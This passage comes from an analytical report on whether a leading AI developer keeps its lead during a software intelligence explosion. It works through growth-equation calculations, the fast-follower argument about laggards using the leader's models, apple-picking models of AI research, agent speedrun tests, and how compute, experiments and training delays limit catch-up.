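A critic of Davidson and Houlden's paper objected that the low-hanging-fruit premise treats the difficulty of an idea as fixed, when an idea that is nearly impossible for one researcher may be easy for another. The paper's estimates come from adding more researchers of human ability, and nobody has data on what happens when the researchers are much smarter than people. The critic imagined a person who could memorise and understand the whole internet. Such a person would approach research differently and might find many easy discoveries that everyone else had missed. If each new AI is the most intelligent researcher so far, it may also find easy discoveries that earlier researchers missed, and past diminishing returns would be a poor guide to its progress.

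If the critic is right, r could stay well above 1 for longer than the historical data suggest. The leader would then benefit most in a race between isolated developers, because its AI would find the new ideas first.

Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from smarter AI rather than more copies, but replied that the model already includes this by converting intelligence into an equivalent number of researchers. Suppose a researcher one standard deviation more productive than average speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5, as much as tripling the number of researchers would. The model assumes that each further step up in ability speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5. The calculation works as long as each step keeps having the same effect, even if no number of average people could ever match a genius.

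Davidson then checked how strongly intelligence affects progress in the model. Its median values imply that a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes researchers progress four times as fast. A separate calculation, based partly on a survey of researchers at AI companies, gave only 2.2 times, which suggested that he might have overestimated the effect of smarter AI. But he accepted that the effect could grow above the human range. No one of equal ability has already found the ideas within the best researcher's reach, so the step from tenth best to best may be worth more than the same step lower down. He suggested testing this with data on the best human researchers. His reply answers the claim that the model leaves out intelligence, but it doesn't settle whether each step in intelligence will keep having the same effect.

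### A ceiling on software efficiency

Even if new ideas keep appearing, there must be some limit to what software can get out of a fixed amount of compute. A pocket calculator will never match a human expert, however good its program. Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI first automates all AI research, software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below this limit.

They reach this range by adding two estimates. The first is the gain from matching human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 computing operations, and they suppose training the first fully automated AI researcher will take about 10^28, so matching human learning would be a 10,000-fold gain, or four orders of magnitude. They widen this to between two and six orders. They then add 4 to 10 orders for learning more efficiently than people do, through better data and through algorithms the brain can't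 run because of its physical structure. Much of this is guesswork. The largest gain they cite from Epoch is two orders of magnitude in three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2, so even the low end of their range would be unprecedented.

In this model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of the software level and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after about a sixth of that distance, when software has improved roughly 70-fold. The leader reaches this point first and begins to slow down while an isolated laggard may still be speeding up. Once the leader is growing more slowly than the laggard, the gap in capability shrinks. A laggard six months behind reaches the ceiling six months after the leader, and their software is then equally good.

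Some parts of AI software may reach their limits much earlier. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that run calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient. AI that is especially good at this kind of work could give the leader a burst of progress that soon runs out. The laggard would get the same burst later, while the leader was looking for improvements elsewhere.

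Catching up at the ceiling also depends on the ceiling staying fixed. As Burtsev points out, a major scientific advance could raise the ceiling, and a leader that kept the advance secret could pull ahead again. Even with equal software, the two developers' models would be unequal if the leader had more compute to train them.

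## What happens when the laggard uses the leader's AI

An isolated laggard has to do its research with weaker AI than the leader's, which is why the leader pulls away when r is above 1. In the fast-follower argument, the laggard uses the leader's AI and so no longer has this handicap. Parker Whitfill, a METR researcher and one of Cunningham's co-authors, makes the argument briefly in *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. Whitfill was objecting to the idea that recursive self-improvement lets whoever is already ahead win the race, and mentioned Amodei's view that it could lock in the US lead over China.

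Whitfill imagined OpenAI training GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. The follower would take the lead after spending far less on research, because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

This works only if GPT-8 can do most of the research that leads to GPT-9 and the follower can get GPT-8. At the end of 2026, models still needed people to direct their research. Access depends on whether OpenAI sells its best model or fails to prevent its theft. Even with a GPT-8 that can do the work, the follower catches up only if GPT-8 makes up for the research the follower skipped and OpenAI doesn't reach GPT-9 first.

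Access to GPT-8 makes up for only part of the research a follower skipped. A follower that rents GPT-8 still trains models with its own methods, perhaps from around the GPT-6 generation, so it has to rediscover the improvements behind GPT-7 and GPT-8. With GPT-8's help, it should do this faster than OpenAI did, because OpenAI had only GPT-6 and GPT-7. A follower that stole the weights could skip more of the work by training GPT-8 further instead of building a new model from scratch, but it would still need better methods to get far beyond GPT-8.

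The weakest premise is that OpenAI won't get to GPT-9 first. OpenAI has GPT-8 before anyone else and can immediately start on GPT-9 with the methods that produced GPT-8, and nothing in the example slows it down. Whitfill's conclusion therefore combines two claims, that a follower can catch up cheaply and that it can overtake the leader, but a follower could catch up cheaply without ever overtaking.

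### Equal access with equal compute

The calculation below builds on the growth equation to check both claims. It is original to this report.

Suppose both developers use the leader's AI for all their research, have the same compute and learn nothing from each other's discoveries. Both then put in the same research effort at every moment, in proportion to the leader's software level. With A_L for the leader's level and A_F for the laggard's, the equation gives:

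growth rate of A_L = k × A_L^λ × A_L^(−β)

growth rate of A_F = k × A_L^λ × A_F^(−β)

The two equations differ only in the last term, which is larger for the laggard because its remaining improvements are easier. Rearranging the equations shows that A_L^β and A_F^β both rise by β × k × A_L^λ per unit of time, so A_L^β − A_F^β never changes.

In this model, A^β measures the total research a developer has put in so far. Once access begins, both developers add the same amount, so the leader's head start stays the same size but becomes a shrinking share of the growing total. The ratio of the leader's software level to the laggard's therefore falls towards 1 but never reaches it.

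If λ and β are both 1, the difference between the leader's and the laggard's software levels stays constant. If the leader starts at 10 and the laggard at 1, the laggard is at 10 when the leader reaches 19, and at 91 when the leader reaches 100. The lead in capability, measured as a ratio, therefore falls from 10 to 1.9 and then to 1.1.

The lead in time shrinks as well. If the leader doubles its software level every six months, a laggard at 1 that relied on its own AI would need about 20 months to reach 10. With the leader's AI, it would need 5.6 months. By the time the leader reaches 100, the laggard is about three weeks behind. Most of this drop happens on the day access begins, before either developer's software has improved, because the lead in time depends on how fast the laggard will progress from then on.

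Whitfill was right that the laggard spends less. To get from 1 to 10, the laggard has to do as much research as the leader did, but the leader's better AI does it in 5.6 months instead of 20 on the same chips, so the laggard uses about 28% as much computing time. It also has to pay for access, which reduces the saving.

Access to the leader's AI makes more difference when r is high. The table repeats the three isolated examples, in which the leader started at level 10 and the laggard at level 1. It also shows the level the laggard would have reached with access by the time the leader reached the same level as in the isolated example.

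| r | Leader's level | Laggard's level with its own AI | Laggard's level with the leader's AI | Lead in capability without access | Lead in capability with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 10 | 16 | 1.9 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 27 | 2.7 | 18 | 10 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 228 | 1.8 | 167 | 128 | 1.36 |

When r is 2, access reduces the gap from a factor of 128 to about 1.36. When r is 0.5, the laggard gains ground even without access, so access only helps it catch up faster.

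The result requires only that the two developers put in equal research effort, whether that effort comes from people, AI or both. If their staff are equally good and AI adds little to what the staff can do, their efforts are nearly equal even without shared access, so giving the laggard the leader's AI changes little. The more of the research AI does, the more the laggard depends on access to the leader's AI.

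### Less compute or weaker AI

A real laggard may have less compute than the leader, and the leader may sell it a weaker model than its own researchers use. Let s be the laggard's research compute as a fraction of the leader's, and let q be the research ability of the best AI the laggard can use as a fraction of that of the leader's best AI. The laggard's research effort is then s × q times the leader's.

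This means that A_F^β rises at (s × q)^λ times the speed of A_L^β. After enough growth, the starting levels hardly matter, and the lead in capability approaches:

(s × q)^(−r)

With equal compute and equal access, s and q are both 1, so the lead tends to 1, as before. If the laggard instead has half the leader's compute and an AI that is 80% as good at research, s × q is 0.4, and the lead tends to 2.5 when r is 1. The laggard would then close most of the gap if the leader started 10 times ahead, but a starting lead of 1.5 would grow toward 2.5. Cunningham and colleagues warn that large gaps in capability could open up even between developers with relatively small gaps in technical skill, and this could still happen if the leader sells the laggard access.

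A high r makes access more valuable to the laggard, but it also makes any shortfall more damaging. With s × q still at 0.4, the lead approaches about 1.6 if r is 0.5 and about 6.3 if r is 2. When r is high, each further improvement takes little extra research, so a developer that keeps doing 2.5 times as much research gets much further ahead.

The estimates of r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* allow a wide range of outcomes. If the laggard has equal compute but an AI only half as good, the lead approaches 2.3-fold at the paper's median r of 1.2 and about 12-fold at its upper value of 3.6. Unequal compute has a larger effect in the paper's model, because research needs compute for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. With full access to the leader's AI but half the compute, the laggard would end up 5.3-fold behind at the median r, compared with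 2.3-fold if experiments needed no compute.

The formula holds only while the rented AI is better than the laggard's own. Suppose r is 0.5, compute is equal and q is 0.25. According to the formula, the laggard is heading for half the leader's software level, but the AI it rents is only a quarter as good as the leader's. Once the laggard's own AI is better than the rented one, it can use its own for research instead, and because r is below 1 it will keep gaining on the leader.

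A leader could also sell its best model after a fixed delay. If it waits three months and its software improves tenfold a year, the laggard gets AI with a q of 10^(−1/4), or 0.56. If recursive self-improvement raises the pace to 1,000-fold a year, the same delay gives a q of only 0.18. To keep q at 0.56, the leader would have to cut the delay to one month. A laggard whose contract guarantees access after three months could therefore end up in a much worse position even if the terms stay the same.

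The laggard in effect has the same access to the leader's AI that the leader had three months earlier. If compute is equal and constant, the laggard therefore approaches the leader's level of three months earlier, whatever the value of r. This leaves it about three months behind at either pace, which is a 1.8-fold gap at the slower pace and a 5.6-fold gap at the faster one.

Anthropic's staff say an unreleased model makes them twice as productive. If they are right, and if productivity is a fair measure of research ability, q would be about 0.5 for a laggard that could rent only Mythos 5.

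### Where easy improvements remain

The growth equation assumes that more effort always produces more progress, so an AI that works for long enough can find any improvement. Current agents seem to run out of ideas before then. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a cheap robot helping a person pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples on the lower branches, including some that the person missed, but it can't reach the rest.

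Let h be the share of apples within the agent's reach, and let H and G be the effort that people and agents have put in, with each multiplied by how quickly they find apples. In this notation, the model is:

share of apples left = h × e^(−H − G) + (1 − h) × e^(−H)

The agent's effort appears only in the first term, so however long it works, it can never reduce the second term, which covers the harder improvements that people haven't yet found. It may start faster than people and then fall behind them. Running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain, because the first run has already found the easy improvements. In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that the agents of March 2026 could improve an already well-optimised algorithm by about as much as a professional could in a week. In another, their estimate is around a month.

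The paper doesn't discuss rival developers, but its model is easy to extend to them. Suppose half the apples are within the agent's reach. The leader's staff have put in two units of effort and the laggard's staff one, so 14% of the apples are left on the leader's tree and 37% on the laggard's. If each developer runs the agent until it finds nothing more, the leader picks another 7% of the apples and the laggard another 18%. If the leader has already done this and the laggard hasn't, the laggard has much more to gain from the next hour of the agent's time.

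Cunningham and Shetty also show how to convert apples into a software level. If β is 1, the level is the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the share of apples left. In the example, the leader is twice as far along as the laggard before either uses the agent. The leader's use of the agent raises its lead in capability to 2.7, and the laggard's use of the same agent cuts that lead to 1.6. The difference in software level is one unit before and after, as in the calculation for equal access. But the laggard then stops gaining from the agent, and the rest of the gap remains until the laggard's people pick more of the high apples or a better agent arrives.

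In a second version of the model, the agents' own research extends their reach. Each generation picks every apple it can reach, and the resulting improvements make the next generation taller. This continues without human help only if enough new apples come within reach at each new height. If the apples are too sparse, the next generation is hardly any taller than the last and the process stalls.

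In this version, a laggard that got the leader's newest agent could clear the low branches in one generation, without first building the shorter robots that the leader needed. If the agent could reach higher than people can, the laggard would draw level, since both developers would have picked the same apples. This is the best case for Whitfill's claim about catching up. It assumes that one generation is long enough for the laggard's agents to pick everything they can reach, which would require a lot of compute. Even then the laggard doesn't pass the leader, because the leader has also picked everything within the agent's reach.

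METR (2026) tested current agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contributors have cut the time from 45 minutes to about 1.4 minutes since May 2024. METR started its agents from a record set in March 2026 and measured each one's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would make as much progress as the agent. Two prolific contributors estimated how long they needed to find an improvement, which implied a cost of very roughly $2,500 for each 1% cut in training time.

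After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. METR retested the final programs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which had seemed to make progress, and found no improvement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains. At the estimated human cost, though, even a $3,000 horizon is worth little more than a 1% cut. METR tested agents working alone, and noted that an agent helping a person might do much better.

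METR expects agents to have shorter horizons on code that earlier agents have improved, because the new agent starts after returns have begun to fall. The apple-picking model predicts this, but METR's runs didn't test it. A laggard whose code only humans have worked on should therefore get more from the leader's agent than the leader does.

The history of the speedrun suggests what such a laggard would gain. Some of the largest improvements came from known techniques, including a bundle that gave a 32% speedup. An agent could probably apply such techniques for a laggard that hadn't caught up with the published literature. AI systems' contributions to the records were smaller, such as gains of about 1.2% from faster library calls and 0.9% from combining two operations. People invented Muon, a new method for adjusting a model during training, which cut the time by 21%. Other developers, including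 the maker of Kimi K2, could use Muon because its inventors published it. If the inventors had kept it secret, a rented agent of the kind METR tested would probably not have rediscovered it.

The laggard's gains would also be uneven. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where they can test ideas cheaply. They expect agents to do less well at pre-training, the long first stage of training, where testing a change at full scale may be expensive. If each developer needs both kinds of improvement, the slower kind can limit the laggard. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' examples, total efficiency A depends on two parts, with 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, and AI can improve only the second. Suppose the leader's first part is at 10 and the laggard's is at 5. As AI improves the second part for both, the leader's total efficiency approaches twice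 the laggard's, so equal access to that AI would not close the gap.

### If being behind raises costs

The fast-follower argument assumes that research is easier for a developer that is further behind. Some economic models of innovation assume the opposite. *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail* (Piazza and Zheng, 2019) models firms that improve product quality in steps. A follower one step behind can innovate as cheaply as the leader, but if it falls two steps behind, its costs are so high that it gives up. The leader therefore has a reason to hurry to a two-step lead. Neither firm then innovates until something brings the follower closer again.

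Piazza and Zheng give two reasons for the rising cost. The first is patents, which may stop followers from using several features of the newest product. James Watt patented the separate condenser for steam engines in 1769. Several rivals designed better engines, but according to Piazza and Zheng, none reached the market until 1804 because they all needed his condenser. The second reason is that followers take longer to learn what the leader knows when there is more to learn.

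Company data from 1962 to 2018 fit part of this account. Firms with a clear lead, such as a market share above 50%, spent less on research as their advantage grew. Leaders would do this if they no longer feared their followers, but it doesn't show that the followers' costs had risen. A leader during an intelligence explosion may also have stronger reasons to keep spending on research than a company whose product already dominates its market.

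In *Two Ways to the Top*, Andrews (2016) lets the follower choose between two approaches to research. The standard approach is more likely to succeed than a "crazy" one, but each unit of research costs more the further behind the follower is. The crazy approach uses little of the leader's knowledge, so its cost doesn't depend on the gap. A follower that falls far enough behind switches to the crazy approach, and a single success with either approach puts it ahead. Andrews took the idea from superconductivity, where two IBM scientists broke the temperature record in the 1980s with a class of materials that the field considered unpromising. Neither was an expert in the organic compounds that others were studying, so they gave up less by trying something else.

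These assumptions conflict less with the growth equation than they seem to. The equation describes how much research the laggard needs for its next improvement, whereas Andrews and Piazza and Zheng describe how much it needs to get past the leader. If λ and β are 1, a leader at 10 needs 10 more units of research to reach 20, a laggard at 5 needs 15, and a laggard at 1 needs 19. Each percentage gain takes less research for the laggard, but it needs more of them to reach the frontier.

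The rising-cost assumption would cause more trouble for the fast-follower argument if being behind made the laggard worse at using the leader's AI. It might lack staff who can choose good experiments, recognise a flawed result or make the rented agent's ideas work with older code. This has the same effect as a lower q. At any moment, the gap in capability narrows only if the laggard's research effort, as a fraction of the leader's, is greater than:

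(A_F / A_L)^(1/r)

If r is 1, a laggard at a tenth of the leader's level must therefore do more than 10% as much effective research as the leader to gain ground. If r is 2, it needs more than 32%, and if r is 0.5, more than 1%. A moderate penalty for being behind doesn't stop the laggard catching up, at least while r is near 1, but a severe one does. The threshold also rises as the laggard gets closer. At half the leader's level with r at 1, it needs more than half the leader's effective research.

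The two reasons for rising costs probably don't apply equally to AI. Developers protect much of their research through secrecy, which, unlike a patent, can't stop a rival from making the same discovery independently. Slow learning is more of a problem, but the leader's AI may reduce it by writing code, explaining published methods and supplying skills that the laggard's staff lack. The AI is currently weakest at research judgement. As it gets better at that, the laggard's costs should depend less on how far behind its own people are.

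### What overtaking would require

With equal access and equal compute, the laggard gets closer to the leader indefinitely but never passes it. For Whitfill's follower to reach GPT-9 first, something else has to favour it. Several things could:

- The follower could have more compute for research. With full access and 20% more compute, a laggard starting at 1 would pass a leader starting at 10 after about 15 months, when both were at about 55. The money it saved by catching up cheaply might pay for the extra chips.
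- It could get more research out of the same AI, for example because its staff choose better experiments. In the model, this works in the same way as having more compute.
- It could learn the leader's discoveries while keeping its own secret. It would then have some improvements that the leader lacked, without having to find all of the leader's again.
- The leader could slow down or stop. If it stopped at 10 and kept renting out its AI, a laggard at 1 would need about 7.8 months to reach it and could then go past. That is longer than the 5.6 months it would need to reach 10 if the leader kept improving the AI it rented out, but in that case the leader would no longer be at 10.
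- The follower could succeed with a different approach. In Andrews' model, one breakthrough is enough to jump ahead however large the gap is. The leader's AI might make such attempts cheaper, though the leader could use it to make the same attempts.

The laggard may need a larger compute advantage to catch up if the AI on sale is weaker than the leader's best. When r is 1 or less, any lasting advantage is eventually enough, because the laggard can switch to its own AI once that AI is better than the rented one. When r is 2, the laggard needs more than 1/√q times the leader's compute, which is about 1.3 times if q stays at 0.56 and 2.4 times if q stays at 0.18.

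A follower that overtakes the leader also has the better AI. The former leader would then need access to the follower's model to benefit from the same catch-up effect, and the follower would have little reason to sell that access.

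## What equal access to the AI leaves unequal

Equal access to the leader's AI lets the laggard gain on the leader by making their research efforts equal, but it does this only if research is limited by a shortage of research assistance. If both developers already have more good ideas than they can test, the one with more chips gets more research done, however good the AI they share.

### Ideas and experiments

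A developer needs compute to run its AI researchers, to run their experiments and to train the final model. A laggard that rents the leader's AI doesn't need chips to run the researchers, but it still needs its own or a cloud company's chips for the experiments and the training. Experiments are a large part of the total. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used more compute for experiments than for final training runs in 2024.

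More AI labour might make up for fewer experiments. A large team of AI researchers could design each test more carefully, run it at a smaller scale and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. Sceptics reply that the researchers would still have to test their ideas eventually, which takes compute.

Whitfill, who made the case for the fast follower, worked with Wu to try to measure how far compute and staff can replace each other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. An elasticity above 1 means the inputs can largely replace each other, while one below 1 means each is of limited use without the other. Compute became much cheaper relative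 to staff over the period and the firms bought far more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.6.

The answer changed when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments at close to the scale of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Their estimate of the elasticity was then −0.1, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Neither estimate deserves much weight, since there were only 27 yearly observations and they had to assume that every firm always used a third as much compute for research as for training. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed.

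The two estimates have opposite implications for a laggard. If labour can replace experiments, a laggard with few chips but enough money can rent more AI researchers and keep up. If it can't, a laggard that runs half as many experiments as the leader will do about half as much research, whichever AI it uses. Access to the leader's AI would then help the laggard little, and the leader would gain little from its head start in AI labour. Whitfill and Wu show that, in that case, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion unless improvements became easier to find as software got better, which they consider implausible.

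A laggard could also train smaller models. In the version of the model with an elasticity near zero, research depends on how many experiments a developer can run at close to the size of its own largest model. A laggard with a tenth of the leader's compute can run as many of these experiments as the leader if its largest model also takes a tenth of the compute to train. Its algorithms could then improve as fast as the leader's, at least for models of that size, but its models would be weaker.

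### Who has the chips

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, treats compute as the deciding factor. In its scenario, China steals American algorithms and model weights but remains three to six months behind through 2028. The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%. The US chips were spread over many companies, and Google, which probably had the most compute, held about 15% of the world total. If China pooled two thirds of its chips in one national project, it would have 10% of the world total, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading US company. That company would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, so the group expected a gap of months rather than years.

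The group doubted that China could make up the difference with talent. In its model, a thousandfold increase in the research workforce, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers, would make progress only 25 times as fast because compute for experiments would run short. By that estimate, having two to four times as many talented people would hardly matter.

Newer figures are worse for China. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. This leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it isn't directly comparable with the older 15%. But if a national project pooled two thirds of the 5%, it would have the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI alone used about 2.5 times as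 many, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Fraction of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 0.91 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.68 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.57 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.35 |

These are median estimates with wide ranges. Google DeepMind's true figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million, so it may have had more than OpenAI.

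The compute share s in the earlier calculations covers only research, whereas these totals include the chips that serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. A laggard with fewer customers can put a larger share of its chips into research. Meta could have matched OpenAI's research compute by using about seven eighths of its chips for research. Among developers this close in compute, the one with more chips also doesn't necessarily have the better models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), DeepMind appears to be behind Anthropic at coding with AI agents, even though it probably had more compute.

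Money can change these shares quickly. The five developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute, so a laggard with funds could rent more. So far the leaders have done most of the renting. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from xAI, a developer that was behind it in AI and is now part of SpaceX. China's six leading AI firms have much less to spend, with about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

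Making more chips takes longer than renting them. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The AI Futures Project thought China might produce significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States strictly enforced its export controls. It accepted that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion did not come until the 2030s.

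### Closing a tenfold gap

Some developers are much further behind in compute than any in the table. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways for such a developer to compete: inventing better methods faster than the leader, copying the leader's methods, and using the leader's models, mainly by training on their answers. Each closes the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute much more than the leader, because doubling the efficiency of both would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

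Scarcity pushes developers to invent. DeepSeek is known for methods that save compute, and a developer with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But a richer developer can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Some inventions also help more at larger scales. Google invented one of these, the Transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models. Epoch AI therefore expects new methods to favour richer developers, if anyone.

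Richer labs can copy poorer ones too, because they read what the poorer labs publish. Copying also hasn't removed the need for experiments, since MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on them than on final training runs. Epoch AI thought training on the answers of a leader's model helps poorer labs the most and might cut the compute they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

Renting the leader's AI for research only partly passes the test. Each hour of the AI's work helps the laggard more than the leader, but a leader with ten times the compute can run ten times as many experiments. By the long-run formula, if research effort is proportional to compute and r is 1, the laggard's software level approaches a tenth of the leader's. The laggard also has a tenth of the leader's compute for its final training run. Since model quality depends roughly on software level times compute,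 the laggard's best model would be about as good as one trained with the leader's software and a hundredth of the leader's compute.

### Whether a compute advantage fades

A hundredfold difference in training compute need not be a hundredfold difference in what the models can do. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on small budgets will approach the best ones. They start from a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs:

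loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the compute used in training, and loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. No model can reach a loss below 1.7, because text is never fully predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above 1.7 by about 30%.

In their model, a modest developer always spends $1,000 on training, while a rich one starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Each year, hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. With these numbers, the formula gives a gap in loss that peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the rich developer is spending 70 times as much. After ten years, the gap has fallen to 0.09, although the rich developer now spends more than 300,000 times as much. Its loss is already so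 close to the limit that extra spending barely lowers it, while shared progress keeps improving the modest developer's model.

This result depends heavily on both developers getting the same algorithms at the same time, whereas a real laggard may have to find them for itself. Gundlach and colleagues also limit their conclusion to models that learn to predict a fixed body of text. They are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or for models trained on AI-generated data. Both can teach a model things that no human text contains, so there may be no nearby limit on the leader's progress. The conclusion may also fail in direct competition, where a small advantage can decide who wins. An intelligence explosion would probably involve reinforcement learning, AI-generated data and direct competition.

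Evidence from real models is mixed too. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap-to-run models were rapidly approaching the best ones on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they instead compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared constant or growing, though they called those data inconclusive.

Another study co-authored by Thompson suggests that compute matters more. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributed 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to training compute. The two studies are compatible, because compute can determine who has the best model even while each additional unit improves performance less.

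The 80% to 90% figure also comes from a period in which compute for the top models grew about 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared across the field contributed only a factor of 7.5. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, algorithms would improve much faster than the supply of chips would grow, so compute would explain less of the progress from one year to the next, though it could still explain much of the difference between two developers at the same date.

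### Work that takes time

Suppose the laggard had as many chips as the leader. Its experiments would still take time to run, and faster thinking would not make them finish sooner. A well-known thought experiment tries to work out how much this matters by comparing three imaginary companies with the same total compute:

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
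| Researchers | 800, of median quality | 4,000, of mixed quality | 200,000, all world-class |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The automated company represents a real one whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. They experience 50 years in one calendar year, so the chips seem to them to run 50 times more slowly.

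Most people would expect the slow company to achieve far less than the normal one, despite its equal compute. The guess in the thought experiment is that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match the slow one. If losing researchers and thinking time hurts that much, gaining them by similar factors should help about as much. Its estimate is therefore that the automated company would progress at least ten times as fast as the normal one, and most likely about 20 times.

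Critics dispute the symmetry. The slow company may fail only because a normal training run takes longer than a week. The author answers by imagining that its chips also run 50 times faster, so that it could finish such a run. A harder objection is that small experiments may not show what works in large models. Methods such as learning from human feedback might have looked useless on a model as small as GPT-2, no matter how many clever researchers tested them. In response, the automated company could train smaller models than its compute allows and hope that faster progress makes up for the lost scale.

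People who do this work gave a wider range of answers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced every employee, giving 900 times as much research labour, while compute kept growing at its recent rate. The researchers expected progress to be roughly 2 to 20 times as fast. One thought ten years of progress would take four or five years, while another thought 60 years of progress would take three. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. They expected the largest gains in small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it.

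These answers show roughly how much access to better AI might help. If every tenfold increase in labour multiplies research speed by the same factor, a 2-fold to 20-fold speedup from 900 times the labour means that ten times the labour makes research about 1.3 to 2.8 times as fast. The AI Futures Project's estimate works out at 2.9 times. A laggard whose own AI does a tenth as much research as the leader's would therefore speed up less than 3-fold, rather than 10-fold, if it got the leader's AI. Before it got access, its weaker AI would have slowed it by the same factor. Five people's guesses about an imaginary company are weak evidence, but they suggest that access to the AI matters less than in a model where labour is the only input.

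Training runs add another delay. *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that even a developer that instantly understood a rival's new methods would have to wait for a training run to finish, while the rival kept improving. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of each pass through the self-improvement loop its "generation time". This can be seconds when an AI rewrites the software around a model, months when it designs a better training run, and decades when it develops a successor to today's chip-printing machines. The fastest loops soon run out of improvements unless the model itself gets better.

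For example, suppose that a generation takes at least three months, the leader doubles its software level each time, and λ and β are both 1. A laggard with equal compute and equal access adds the same amount per generation as the leader:

| Months | Leader's level | Laggard's level | Lead in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 11 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 40 | 31 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 80 | 71 | 1.1 |

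The capability gap closes much as it did without the delay, but the leader's lead in time stops shrinking. At nine months the laggard is only about 11% below the leader, but its next model, which will pass the leader's current level, is three months away. Without the delay, it would have been less than a month behind by then. The laggard might close a gap this small sooner by fine-tuning its existing model, but it can't close the gap that way after a large jump by the leader.

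The same minimum limits the leader to at most four generations a year, however good its AI becomes. The leader can therefore pull ahead by about one more generation while the laggard trains a model, and this sets the laggard back further if each generation brings a larger gain. If the generation time stops falling and every generation brings the same proportional gain, growth becomes exponential, and the lead in capability stops widening as long as the laggard's delay stays fixed.

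A leader with more compute can run more experiments at once, but it has no more calendar time than the laggard. Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. The more research is limited by waiting for experiments to finish, the less the leader's extra compute helps.

### Data, infrastructure and know-how

Developers also differ in the data they hold, the systems they have built and what their staff have learned. Mertens and colleagues tried to measure the combined effect of these differences by comparing how much performance companies got from the same amount of training compute. They estimated that DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Companies that made smaller models seemed to have the largest advantages, though that pattern was not statistically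 significant.

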